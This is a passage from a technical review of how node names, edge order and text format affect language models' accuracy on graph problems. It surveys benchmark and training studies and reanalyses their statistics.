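An experimenter who doesn't control the order of the edges may blame the labels for what the order has done. Herbst and colleagues' example prompt with 19 nodes shows how far edges can move. It asks for a shortest path from node 12 to node 19, and one correct answer is 12, 1, 6, 17, 19. In their relabelled version of the graph, the same route is 1, 10, 17, 9, 12. Here are the positions of its four edges among the 33 edges in each version of the prompt:

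| Version of the edge list | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, breadth-first order | 2 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| Original labels, sorted | 5 | 3 | 22 | 33 |
| New labels, sorted | 2 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| Original labels, shuffled | 20 | 27 | 14 | 13 |

The original prompt lists the steps in the order a solver needs them, so one reading from left to right is enough to follow the route. In the relabelled and sorted list, the last three steps are in reverse order. If a model solves the original prompt but fails the relabelled one, the new names may have confused it, or it may have relied on the next edge appearing later in the list.

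The change in accuracy that Herbst and colleagues report combines new labels with the switch from breadth-first to sorted order, and their other results help to separate the two. Write O_bfs for accuracy on the original prompts, O_sorted for accuracy with the original labels and sorted edges, and R_sorted for accuracy on the relabelled prompts. Then

R_sorted − O_bfs = (R_sorted − O_sorted) + (O_sorted − O_bfs).

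Only the first bracket involves a change of labels. The second can be calculated from the results on edge order. For G1-3B, sorting the edges without relabelling the nodes lowered accuracy from 70% to 62% at topological sorting, from 79% to 71% at deciding whether a graph is bipartite, and from 90% to 85% at detecting cycles. Each task had only 100 graphs, so some of these drops may be due to chance. Anyone comparing the relabelled prompts with the originals would still attribute all of these drops to relabelling.

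The mistake would be much worse if the experimenter shuffled the edges after relabelling. G1-3B's accuracy at counting triangles would probably fall by about 40 points, which would look like extreme sensitivity to names, even though shuffling the edges causes the same drop when every label stays the same.

Edges change places even when both versions are sorted, as the table shows. Replacing the labels in place would keep the four steps at positions 2, 3, 10 and 32. Any change in accuracy would then come from the names, and any further change after sorting would come from the new positions. Herbst and colleagues' design can't separate these two effects, although averaging over ten labellings does keep the result from depending on one unlucky arrangement.

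### Changes of format

Herbst and colleagues also rewrote the original edge lists, with the same labels, in three formats common in training data: JSON, NetworkX code, and code for PyG, a Python library for graph neural networks.

G1-7B scored highest with the format it was trained on in 28 of the 49 tasks. Qwen-7B scored highest with JSON in 24 tasks, but its average with JSON was only 34%, about the same as with the original format. gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% with every format except PyG.

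Most of the drop in accuracy came with PyG, especially for G1. G1-3B's accuracy at counting edges was 97% with both the original format and JSON, 98% with NetworkX and 11% with PyG. With PyG, its accuracy at listing a node's neighbours fell from 94% to 40%. gpt-oss-120B counted edges almost as well with PyG (88%) as with the original format (90%).

Herbst and colleagues class all three as changes of syntax, but PyG also changes how the edges are laid out. It lists the first node of every edge in one row and the second node in another, and includes every undirected edge in both directions. The example graph with 33 edges becomes two rows of 66 numbers each. To find what the 50th number in the first row connects to, a model has to locate the 50th number in the second. JSON and NetworkX keep the two ends of each edge side by side. The PyG results are therefore weak evidence about whether code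 or punctuation distracts a model, since the format also makes the edges harder to read.

To compare models, Herbst and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of accuracy over the four formats for each task and averaged it over the tasks:

| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.98 (3B) | 5.86 (7B) |
| G1 | 9.69 (3B) | 10.51 (7B) |
| gpt-oss | 5.41 (20B) | 3.45 (120B) |

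The values are in percentage points. G1 was the most sensitive to format, largely because of PyG. Qwen's values were lower partly because it scored close to zero in every format on many of the harder tasks, which left little room for variation.

### Are larger models more robust?

In their abstract, Herbst and colleagues report that larger models without graph training are more robust. The format results support this for gpt-oss-120B, which was both the most accurate model and the least variable. gpt-oss-20B was only slightly less variable than Qwen-7B (5.41 against 5.86 points), although its accuracy was much higher and so could have fallen further.

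The evidence on relabelling is weaker. When comparing accuracy, Herbst and colleagues observed a noticeable decline on several easy tasks, "particularly when using the G1 and gpt-oss models". Their discussion of how far numerical answers spread under relabelling compares only Qwen and G1. The general statement about larger models therefore does not establish that they are less sensitive to node labels, and the results on some easy tasks suggest the opposite.

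These models also differ in more than size. The gpt-oss models come from another company and write out their reasoning, so they can reorganise a badly ordered list before they answer. Writing out the reasoning takes time, and on a single graphics processor gpt-oss-120B averaged 31.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.9 seconds for Qwen-7B and 1.2 seconds for G1-7B.

Comparing models within a family removes most of these differences. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters left Qwen's variability across formats almost unchanged and slightly increased G1's. Only gpt-oss became clearly less variable with size. The gpt-oss models are the only ones in the study that reason at length, so the benefit may depend on reasoning as much as on the number of parameters.

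## Tests that change the kind of name given to nodes

Herbst and colleagues relabelled each graph with the same integers and changed only which node had which number. Other researchers have replaced the integers with large random numbers, words, personal names or meaningless strings. These replacements also leave the graph unchanged, but they change more of the text than a permutation does, so a fall in accuracy has more possible causes.

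### What changes along with the name

Take the ring 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 again, and replace 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 8392, 104, 7315 and 560. The edges become

8392-104, 8392-560, 104-7315, 7315-560.

Node labels can differ in length. A model usually reads a one-digit number as a single token but may split 8392 into two or more. To find the node's other edges, it then has to match several tokens in the right order, and other labels may share some of them. Longer labels also lengthen the prompt. A graph with 33 edges mentions its labels 66 times, so each extra token per label adds 66 tokens.

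The new numbers are also no longer consecutive. If an adjacency list covers nodes 0 to 9 in order, the entry for node 7 is the eighth, so the label works as an index. The highest number also shows how many nodes there are. Random numbers remove both aids, which permuting the integers leaves in place.

Words and personal names add associations from a model's training. For example, the model may have learned that two countries share a border or that two characters are friends, and this can agree or conflict with the edges in the prompt.

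Some tests also give one node several names, so the model must also work out which names refer to the same node. Suppose the prompt lists the ring as 0-1, 0-3, B-2, 2-3 and says that B is another name for node 1. A model that misses this would treat the graph as a chain of five nodes, 1-0-3-2-B, instead of a ring of four. It could then answer incorrectly even if it reasoned correctly about the chain.

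### Integers and personal names in 2023

Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk Like a Graph*, compared nine ways of writing a graph, using 500 random graphs with 5 to 20 nodes. Two used integers for the nodes, six used personal names and one used letters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of PaLM 62B, a Google model, for five of the nine ways. The first three columns of results come from prompts that included worked examples with reasoning steps, and the last comes from prompts with only the question.

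| Names and wording of edges | Neighbours of a node | Number of edges | Number of nodes | Number of nodes, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, pairs in brackets | 71.2 | 25.2 | 57.0 | 18.8 |
| Integers, each node with its neighbours | 75.0 | 21.4 | 57.6 | 15.6 |
| Common first names, "are friends" | 14.6 | 7.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Politicians' first names, "are connected" | 16.6 | 9.2 | 22.6 | 24.2 |
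| Letters, arrows | 17.4 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 24.0 |

Fatemi and colleagues concluded that integer names help with questions whose answer is a number, because the input and output then have the same form. The advantage was very large when the prompts included worked examples. But without examples, the integer prompts did worse than all the others at counting nodes.

The worked examples may have taught the model a shortcut. If the nodes run from 0 to 8, adding one to the last label gives the number of nodes without counting. The shortcut can't explain the gains on the other two questions. Random integer labels would have been a useful control, since they keep the answer in the same form as the labels but remove the shortcut.

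When the prompt contained only the question, personal names gave the highest accuracy on two yes-or-no tasks, but neither score is evidence of better reasoning. Names of *Game of Thrones* characters were best for deciding whether two nodes share an edge (49.0%), but about 54% of these questions had the answer "no", so always answering "no" would have beaten every set of names. Common first names were best for detecting cycles (82.0%), but about 82% of the graphs contained a cycle, so always answering "yes" would have matched that score.

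The names can also affect whether a model gives a usable answer. A newer and smaller model, PaLM 2 XS, scored 0% on the cycle task when the nodes had common first names. Always answering "no" would have scored about 18%, so the model probably gave many replies that the scoring program did not recognise as a yes or a no.

Most of these comparisons change both the names and the wording of the edges. No prompt combined integers with "are friends", for example. Two of the prompts differ only in their names. Both describe a social network whose members "are connected", but one uses common first names and the other uses politicians' first names. With only the question in the prompt, PaLM 62B's accuracy differed by at most 1.4 percentage points between these two prompts on each of the six tasks. Changing the wording of the edges had a larger effect on counting a node's neighbours, where keeping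 the common first names but replacing "are connected" with "are friends" lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 11.2%.

### Ordered numbers, random numbers and random characters

Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and kept the wording fixed. They asked whether a path joins two nodes and required the model to write out the path if it found one. The 500 questions used small graphs with about ten nodes on average. In 250 questions the two nodes were connected, by shortest paths of one to five edges. In 200 the nodes lay in separate parts of the graph, and in the other 50 one node had no edges.

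Node names were consecutive numbers, random numbers up to 10,000 or random five-character strings. In the "valid path" column, a "yes" counts as correct only if the path GPT-4 wrote exists in the graph. All values are percentages.

| Format | Names | Accuracy | Accuracy with valid path | Accuracy on nodes in separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency list | Ordered numbers | 81 | 78 | 53 |
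| Adjacency list | Random numbers | 77 | 69 | 41 |
| Adjacency list | Random characters | 77 | 70 | 43 |
| Edge list | Ordered numbers | 87 | 83 | 69 |
| Edge list | Random numbers | 83 | 76 | 59 |
| Edge list | Random characters | 81 | 76 | 55 |

GPT-4 recognised at least 94% of the connected pairs at every distance, whatever the nodes were named. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from pairs in separate parts of the graph, where random names made GPT-4 more likely to report a path that didn't exist.

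Random names also led to more mistakes in the paths. With adjacency lists, GPT-4 wrote a valid path for 93% of node pairs one or two edges apart when the nodes had ordered numbers, and for 81% when they had random numbers. Overall accuracy with valid paths fell from 78% to 69%, a drop of more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Dai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 benefits from a kind of memory, because graphs are usually described with ordered numbers. But both kinds of random name are also longer than small integers and do not form a sequence, so the results fit several explanations. A test with consecutive large numbers, such as 5001 to 5010, would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the model would depend on the sequence, and if it stayed low, the length or unfamiliarity of the labels would be a likelier cause.

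### Names that carry meaning

Dai and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on graphs of related English words, such as "hairpiece", "attire" and "clothing", labelling each node with either a string of digits or the word itself. When the graphs were given as edge lists, average accuracy rose only from 71.7% with digits to 72.6% with words, but this average combines two larger changes in opposite directions.

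When the words were five or more edges apart, GPT-4 correctly said that a path existed 92% of the time with real names and 65% with digits. But it wrote a valid path for only 5% of these pairs with real names, and for none with digits. On pairs where the only path ran in the wrong direction, accuracy fell from 17.5% with digits to 7.5% with real names. Real names therefore made GPT-4 more likely to say "yes", perhaps because the words seemed related, but it didn't write a valid path for most of the extra correct answers. Real names did help with short paths. For words one edge apart, the share of valid paths rose from 64% with digits to 97% with real names.

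Replacing real names with invented ones of the same kind better isolates the effect of familiarity. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) did this with graphs of facts about countries, each with 200 edges. It tested seven models on five kinds of question, including which country has the most links and how two countries are connected. Across all models and tasks, switching to invented names changed accuracy by only 0.2%, while choosing a better text format improved overall accuracy by up to 17.5 percentage points.

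Markowitz and colleagues point out that memorised facts were unlikely to help with their questions. Knowing how many countries border France is no use if the prompt contains only some of those borders. The small average change could also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Still, the result is good evidence that unfamiliar names alone don't make graph questions much harder, as long as they look like ordinary names.

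Names can matter more when a model associates them directly with the answer. Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, gave six models graphs of the connections between 116 brain regions and asked whether each graph came from a person with ADHD. The data covered 768 people, 280 of them with the diagnosis. One version used numbers in the edges and gave each region's name in a separate key, while another put the names in the edges.

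The two versions contain the same information, so the answers should not change. But when the names moved from the key into the edges, the share of people with ADHD that Llama 3.1 8B recognised rose from 13% to 53%, while its accuracy on the others fell from 84% to 50%. The model answered "ADHD" more often, but its balanced accuracy stayed near chance, at 49% with the key and 51% with the names in the edges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed in the opposite direction, recognising 53% of the people with ADHD with the key and 34% with the names in the edges, so the models did not share one association between the names and the disorder.

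Roy and Saifuddin also tested a version that numbered the nodes and gave no key. A different answer on that version is not necessarily a mistake, because the identity of a brain region is legitimate medical evidence. Tests with meaningful names therefore need questions that a model can answer from the edges alone, such as the length of a shortest path.

### Four kinds of name in GRIT

Yuan and colleagues used exactly that question to test eight models other than GRAIN on their GRIT benchmark, with four kinds of name:

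- canonical: small integers or labels such as v1 and v2
- random: numbers from 1 to 10,000 in no sequence
- semantic: meaningful names, such as those of streets and markets
- mixed: meaningless strings, names of different types and aliases for the same node

Every graph appeared in both a standard question and a story, such as one about finding the shortest walk to a hospital. Most of the eight models are small or date from 2025. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the standard questions. The last two columns give the variance that Yuan and colleagues report across the four kinds of name and the variance expected from chance, both in units of 10⁻⁴.

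| Model | Canonical | Random | Semantic | Mixed | Observed variance | Chance variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 83.33 | 66.67 | 75.00 | 70.00 | 52.5 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | 96.61 | 91.53 | 93.22 | 96.67 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-plus | 80.39 | 82.00 | 82.35 | 84.31 | 2.6 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.33 | 13.33 | 51.67 | 40.00 | 292.0 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 37.21 | 23.26 | 41.86 | 22.73 | 94.8 | 49.7 |
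| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 61.67 | 51.67 | 58.33 | 60.00 | 19.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.00 | 40.00 | 51.67 | 51.67 | 67.6 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.00 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 13.33 | 17.4 | 13.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that changing the node names causes "severe instability" in all the models. Whether the scores support this depends on how many questions each percentage is based on. GRIT's test set has 360 graphs for six tasks, or 60 per task if they are evenly divided. GPT-5-nano's scores correspond exactly to 50, 40, 45 and 42 correct answers out of 60. The percentages for DeepSeek 3.2, Qwen-plus and Kimi imply slightly fewer questions, between 43 and 60.

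Even if names had no effect, four samples of 60 answers would rarely give the same accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is A and each sample has n independent answers, the expected variance between samples is

A(1 − A) / n.

GPT-5-nano's average accuracy was 73.75%, so the variance expected from chance is 0.7375 × 0.2625 / 60, or about 32 × 10⁻⁴. The observed variance of 52.5 × 10⁻⁴ is larger, but a variance calculated from only four values is very uncertain. Chance alone would produce a variance at least this large about 18% of the time.

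For four samples, the observed variance has to be about 2.6 times the variance expected by chance to be significant at the 5% level. On the standard questions, Gemini's is eight times the expected variance, which would happen by chance only about once in 40,000 tests. No other model reaches the threshold on the standard questions, and no model reaches it on the stories. Without Gemini's results on the standard questions, the observed variance is on average slightly smaller than chance predicts. The variances therefore support the claim of severe instability only for Gemini on the standard questions.

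### A cost of random numbers

A calculation for each model separately can miss an effect that they have in common. Averaging the scores of all eight models gives these percentages:

| Questions | Canonical | Random | Semantic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.6 | 46.5 | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Stories | 52.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 |

On the standard questions, random numbers lowered average accuracy by 10 points compared with canonical names. This is about 3.6 standard errors if all the answers are independent, and the average fall is the same without Gemini. Seven of the eight models did worse with random numbers, so random numbers probably do lower accuracy, although the results for most individual models are too noisy to show it. Aliases and meaningless strings lowered average accuracy by only about 2 points, which is well within the noise.

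Random numbers no longer lower accuracy in the stories. For Gemini, they were the worst names in the standard questions (13%) and the best in the stories (68%). One possible reason is that each edge in these graphs has a numerical length, which a model may confuse with a node's number in a standard question. A story that gives distances in kilometres makes the two easier to tell apart. This would also explain why Gemini did much better with semantic names than with either kind of number on the standard questions, but nobody appears to have tested it.

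Yuan and colleagues also report that, in the stories, the models they class as closed did slightly worse with canonical names than with semantic ones. The difference averaged about 5 points across five models, or 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

The tests use the same graphs for all four kinds of name, so a paired test would be more sensitive than these calculations. GPT-5-nano answered 50 standard questions correctly with canonical names and 40 with random numbers. If the change to random numbers lost it ten correct answers and gained it none, McNemar's statistic would be 10²/10 = 10, above the 5% threshold of 3.8. If it lost 20 and gained ten, the statistic would be 10²/30 = 3.3, which is not significant. Both cases would give the same published percentages, so distinguishing them requires the results for each graph.

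## Training experiments on invariance and shortcuts

The tests so far examined models that were already trained. When such a model fails after relabelling, the cause may be its training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. In a training experiment, the experimenter chooses the data and so knows which shortcuts a model could learn from it.

Such an experiment could use bipartite matching. The experimenter trains one copy of a model on graphs whose two sides are always numbered in separate blocks, as in Erdős, and a second copy on the same graphs with random labels, then tests both copies on test graphs of each kind. If the first copy succeeds only on graphs numbered in blocks, while the second succeeds on both kinds, the first has learned to rely on the numbering.

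Random labels also change which solutions training favours. Training usually lowers the average of −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For a question with an invariant answer, take p̄(y), the average of that probability over all labellings. Because −log is a convex function,

−log p̄(y) ≤ (1/n!) Σ_ℓ −log p(y | T, S(G, ℓ)).

If all labellings are equally common in training, every model has an invariant counterpart that does at least as well. This doesn't guarantee that training will find the invariant solution, or that the solution will be a good one. If the labels are informative, a shortcut that ignores the edges can do just as well as an invariant model.

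### NLGift and transfer between patterns

An early set of training experiments came from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* They built NLGift, a benchmark of 37,000 problems, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B on one kind of problem before testing them on another. The graph tasks were connectivity, shortest path, topological sorting and maximum flow, usually with 500 training problems. Five things could change between training and test:

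- semantic: the wording and the kind of node name
- numerical: the range of edge weights or capacities
- structural: the size of the graphs, how a program generated them, or how many triangles they had
- reasoning: the graph task itself
- real-world: from graph problems to commonsense questions and planning

Transfer counted as significant if training improved accuracy on the new kind of problem at the 1% level. For "strong recovery", it also had to achieve at least 80% of the gain from training on the new kind directly. The recovered share is

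(A_transfer − A_untrained) / (A_direct − A_untrained),

with all three accuracies measured on the new kind. For example, GPT-3.5 got 73.6% of connectivity questions about friendships right before training, 95.0% after training on friendships and 82.6% after training on numbered nodes. It recovered 9.0 of 21.4 points, or 42%.

For semantic changes, 33 of 48 combinations of training and test data showed significant transfer and 10 showed strong recovery. Numerical changes did little harm on shortest paths, where GPT-3.5 scored 58.8% on decimal weights after training on small integers and 58.4% after training on decimals. On maximum flow, only 3 of 12 combinations showed both significant transfer and strong recovery. When the task changed, 8 of 24 combinations showed significant transfer and none showed strong recovery. On the real-world problems, training helped significantly in 6% of cases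 and lowered accuracy in 69%.

Only the semantic change involved node names, and it usually changed the wording too. But two of the four styles used integers, which allows a partial comparison. After training on either integer style, Llama-2's accuracy on connectivity rose 14 points on the other, while on the styles with letters or people's names it changed by between −2.0 and +0.2 points. This suggests a strong dependence on names for connectivity. The pattern did not recur on shortest paths, where Llama-2 recovered 51% and 59% of the possible gain when the nodes kept integer names and between 29% and 81% when they did not.

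Zhang and colleagues interpret the poor transfer between tasks as a sign that models memorise patterns. This is weak evidence, because a model could learn a correct method for shortest paths without learning one for topological sorting. The results for graph size are stronger evidence, because the task stayed the same. After training on topological sorting with 3 to 10 nodes, Llama-2 solved 88.4% of problems of that size but 2.2% of those with 11 to 25 nodes. Training on the larger graphs raised accuracy on them to 34.4%.

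In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, much the same team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on shortest paths was 50.4% after the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 24.2% when the reward checked only the final solution, but raised it to 93.2% when the reward also checked the written steps and penalised invented edges.

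They report significant gains on five of eight real-world tasks for at least one version of the training, which softens NLGift's negative result. The version with checked steps has an average relative gain of 36.5%, but its average score across the eight tasks fell from 45.3% to 40.7%. The relative gain comes from one planning task, where accuracy rose from 7.4% to 37.0%.

### What G1's training rewarded

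*G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines worked solutions with rewards. It trains Qwen models on the 100,000 training questions in Erdős, 2,000 for each of its 50 tasks.

The optional first stage is a warm-up. A larger Qwen model attempted about 100 questions per task eight times each, and a program kept the solutions that reached the right answer. The smaller model then trained on about 4,500 of these solutions. In the second stage, 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the model writes five answers to each question and a program gives each answer a reward r_i. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

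A_i = (r_i − mean of the five rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If two of the five answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the right answers have an advantage of about 1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82. If all five are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, which is why the warm-up helps on hard tasks. The warm-up raised the 3B model's final accuracy from 50.1% to 59.8%. The original Qwen model scored 22.7%.

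The reward depends on the final answer, so a rule about node numbers that happens to give the right answer earns the same 1.22 as a full search of the graph. G1's training data made such rules possible. Every graph had 5 to 35 nodes with integer labels, and the text was always an edge list. Herbst and colleagues add that the edges were listed breadth-first from node 1 and that the bipartite matching problems numbered their nodes in blocks. G1's accuracy was more sensitive to relabelling than Qwen's. But nobody trained a second G1 on randomly relabelled graphs, so it is plausible but unproven that the fixed labels led to the later failures.

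Guo and colleagues also tested G1 on GraphArena, a benchmark whose social networks use people's names instead of integers. Average accuracy for the 7B model rose from 28.8% before training to 41.1% after it. On the easier problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 99% for finding common neighbours but fell from 70% to 62% for finding the distance between two nodes. These results show that some skills carry over to new names, but they don't establish invariance because the benchmark did not present the same graphs with integers for comparison.

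Herbst and colleagues also tested G1 on 12 new questions about eigenvalues and related quantities. Relabelling cannot change a graph's eigenvalues, since PAPᵀ has the same ones as A. G1-7B made smaller errors than Qwen-7B on only 7 of the 12 questions. In the answers they read, G1-7B tended to begin with a proper calculation and fall back on rules of thumb as the work grew longer.

### GRAIN: reading the graph and calling a program

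Yuan and colleagues varied the node names in the training data. They trained their model GRAIN, which is based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,160 graphs. Each graph appeared as both a standard question and a story for each of GRIT's four kinds of name, giving eight versions.

GRAIN answers a question in four steps:

1. It identifies the task and plans which algorithm to use.
2. It writes out the graph in a fixed format, with every edge and weight, and names the algorithm and its inputs.
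3. A program runs that algorithm and inserts the result into the text.
4. GRAIN states the final answer or calls the program again.

Training began with worked examples of this procedure and continued with reinforcement learning. A badly formatted reply gets a penalty. Any other reply gets

R = r_answer + |Ê ∩ E| / |Ê ∪ E|,

where r_answer rewards a correct answer, E is the set of true edges and Ê the set that the model wrote down. An edge has to have the right weight to count as a match. The fraction is called the Jaccard index. If the model copies three edges of a four-node ring correctly and gets the fourth wrong, the two sets share three edges out of five different ones, so this part of the reward is 0.6.

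The training program translates the node names into a common set before comparing the model's edges with those of the true graph. Yuan and colleagues call this part a "Structure Invariance Reward". It rewards correct extraction in each renamed version separately and doesn't compare the model's replies across versions, though replies that all match the true graph also match each other.

The program that runs the algorithms accounts for most of the success. The same base model averaged 37.1% over six tasks after supervised training to reason in text, and 89.1% after supervised training to use the program. Reinforcement learning raised the latter score to 95.8%.

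In their ablations, Yuan and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time to show what the other parts contribute. ARPO is their reinforcement learning method, which tries out extra continuations where the model is uncertain, and GRPO is the simpler method used for G1. The chance column is calculated as in the previous section, assuming that the 2,760 test questions are split evenly among the four naming schemes. Both variances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

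| Version | Accuracy (%) | Gap between standard questions and stories (points) | Variance across names | Variance expected from chance | Graphs recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAIN | 96.76 | 1.14 | 4.64 | 4.5 | 97.28 |
| No diverse naming | 79.21 | 4.11 | 341.83 | 23.9 | not reported |
| No structure reward | 84.73 | 11.14 | 14.65 | 18.8 | 63.10 |
| GRPO instead of ARPO | 96.51 | 1.17 | 7.05 | 4.9 | 95.22 |

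Without diverse naming, the variance across names is 14 times what chance would produce, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. For the full model, the variance is about what chance would produce. The calculation is rough because the four schemes use the same graphs, so their results are not independent, but chance is very unlikely to explain a factor of 14.

Removing the structure reward lowered accuracy by 12 points and increased the gap between standard questions and stories tenfold, but the variance across names stayed within the range of chance. Varied names in training therefore seem to protect against changes of name, and the structure reward mainly against changes of wording.

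Without the structure reward, the model answered 84.73% of the questions correctly but recovered only 63.10% of the graphs exactly, so it answered at least 21% of the questions correctly despite extracting the wrong graph. This is easy on some tasks. For example, a model that misses an edge can still find the shortest path if that path doesn't use the edge, and a reward for answers alone doesn't penalize the mistake.

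A model given only supervised training with the program recovered 90.21% of the graphs. If the version without the structure reward started from that model, as the full GRAIN did, reinforcement learning on answers alone made it worse at recovering graphs.

GRAIN's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 88.0% on stories and names held out of training, while the accuracy of the supervised version with the program fell further, from 89.1% to 73.3%. GRAIN learned to read a graph reliably under changed names and to choose a suitable algorithm, but a program found the paths and tours, so GRAIN's accuracy is not evidence that the language model could find them itself.

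### Learning the algorithm with random words as labels

In *Less is More*, Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters, to solve graph problems without such a program. The 12,000 training examples used directed graphs of 20 to 100 nodes. The tasks were counting nodes, counting a node's outgoing edges, and using depth-first or breadth-first search to determine whether one node can be reached from another.

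Each prompt lists the graph's edges as pairs of integers and gives a key that assigns a random dictionary word to each integer, so the words contain no information about the edges. The question names two nodes using only their words. To answer it, the model looks up the corresponding integers, then writes out the search step by step.

The most successful method was LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The resulting model answered 98.2% of depth-first and 99.6% of breadth-first questions correctly. On graphs with 140 to 160 nodes, it scored above 99% on both.

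A further test used a kind of graph that never appeared in training, consisting of either one large ring or two smaller ones. Every node in a ring has the same number of neighbours, so counting how often the text mentions each node doesn't help. The model still scored 99.8%, and it scored 88% on rings of 200 nodes, where it had to follow a path for 100 steps. This is good evidence that the model learned a search procedure rather than a statistical shortcut.

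Shirai and colleagues did not ask the same question under different labels, but the model's very high accuracy limits how often relabelling can change its answer. If each question has one right answer and the model's accuracy over random labellings is A, at most 2(1 − A) of pairs of replies can disagree, which is 0.8% for breadth-first search. This limit applies to new draws of the random words but not to changes in the integers, which the words do not replace. Common graph-generating programs number the nodes of a path in order and give the centre of a star the number 0, so the integers could still hold clues unless the experimenter shuffles them too.

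The trained model was less successful at reading unfamiliar text. One test used logic puzzles that amount to following links between invented words. The model solved 99.8% of them when the experimenters converted the statements into the format used in training, and 77.4% when the untrained model did the conversion. As with GRAIN, extracting the graph and reasoning about it are separate skills, and here extraction was weaker.

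The model needed a little extra training for new tasks. It at first scored 34.8% at detecting whether a node lies on a cycle, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often kept searching after it had returned to its starting point. Training on thirty examples raised its score to 99.4%. The same examples brought Phi-4-mini without the earlier training to 78.0%. This result contrasts with the poor transfer between tasks in NLGift, although the models, training sets and tasks all differ.

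Random labels can also be redrawn before every prediction. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) presents PENCIL, a transformer that predicts missing edges. PENCIL puts the two nodes in question in fixed positions and numbers the others at random. A theorem shows that relabelling the graph then leaves the probability of each output unchanged, although two runs with different random numbers can still disagree. The theorem holds for any function applied after the random numbering, including an untrained network, so this invariance is not evidence of what the model has learned.

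### Training on every order

Varied training data can also reduce sensitivity to order. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studied arithmetic and logic problems in which each value depends on earlier ones, so that the problem forms a directed graph. The paper's method, MEND, adds copies of each training question with the sentences shuffled and irrelevant facts inserted, which leaves the answer unchanged. MEND does not rename the nodes.

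The table gives Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy (in per cent) on arithmetic problems. "Solution order" means that the facts appear in the order a solver needs them.

| Training data | Solution order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 77.6 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| Original questions, more worked solutions | 79.6 | 44.1 | 32.9 |
| MEND | 80.8 | 80.0 | 80.8 |

The three models differ by about 3 points in solution order, but MEND leads by more than 40 points in reversed order. Extra training examples alone can't explain this lead, because adding worked solutions without shuffling the questions had almost no effect. Set-LLM's design rules out any effect of order, but MEND doesn't guarantee this for any particular question.

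### Separating invariance from higher accuracy

Consistency usually rises with accuracy, so an experiment can show that training taught invariance itself only if it compares models of similar accuracy. Herbst and colleagues made this distinction for G1 and attributed its consistency mainly to its accuracy.

Yao and colleagues' results separate the two more clearly, since models that were almost equally accurate in solution order had very different accuracies in the other orders. For names, the best evidence comes from GRAIN's ablations. Accuracy was fairly similar without diverse naming (79%) and without the structure reward (85%), but the version without diverse naming had 23 times as much variance across names, which accuracy can't explain. As before, the variance could miss changes on individual graphs.

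NLGift and G1's original evaluation report accuracy on different kinds of problem, but these results cannot show whether training made a model more invariant or improved it generally. *Less is More* can distinguish the two only where accuracy is so high that the model's answers can't vary much.

None of these studies trained two otherwise identical language models, one on graphs with fixed integer labels and the other on graphs with randomly permuted labels. That comparison would bear most directly on relabelling. An experimenter could control for accuracy by saving both models at several points during training and comparing versions that are equally accurate on graphs with the fixed labels. If the model trained on permuted labels still changed fewer of its answers when the nodes were relabelled, higher accuracy could not be the reason.

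## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far judged models by their answers, but two models can reach the same answers by different means. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found that a transformer trained on shortest paths picks its next step by comparing distances between learned vectors for the edges. The paper contrasts this with an earlier six-layer model, trained on paths in binary trees, that repeats a search step in layer after layer. A model can also work out a graph's structure internally and then fail to use it, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the information.

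Researchers investigate either possibility by examining activations, the vectors a network computes for each token in each layer. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether two nodes share an edge. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but this evidence is correlational because the model may never use the information. The other tool is intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

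### Patterns that build up layer by layer

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sequence to Structure*, trained small transformers from scratch to find a given pattern, such as a triangle, in a directed graph. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but had only two to five layers and represented each token as a vector of 384 numbers. Each prompt gave a graph of 4 to 16 nodes as an adjacency list or an edge list, followed by the pattern, and the model had to output the numbers of the nodes that form it. No test graph was isomorphic to a training graph.

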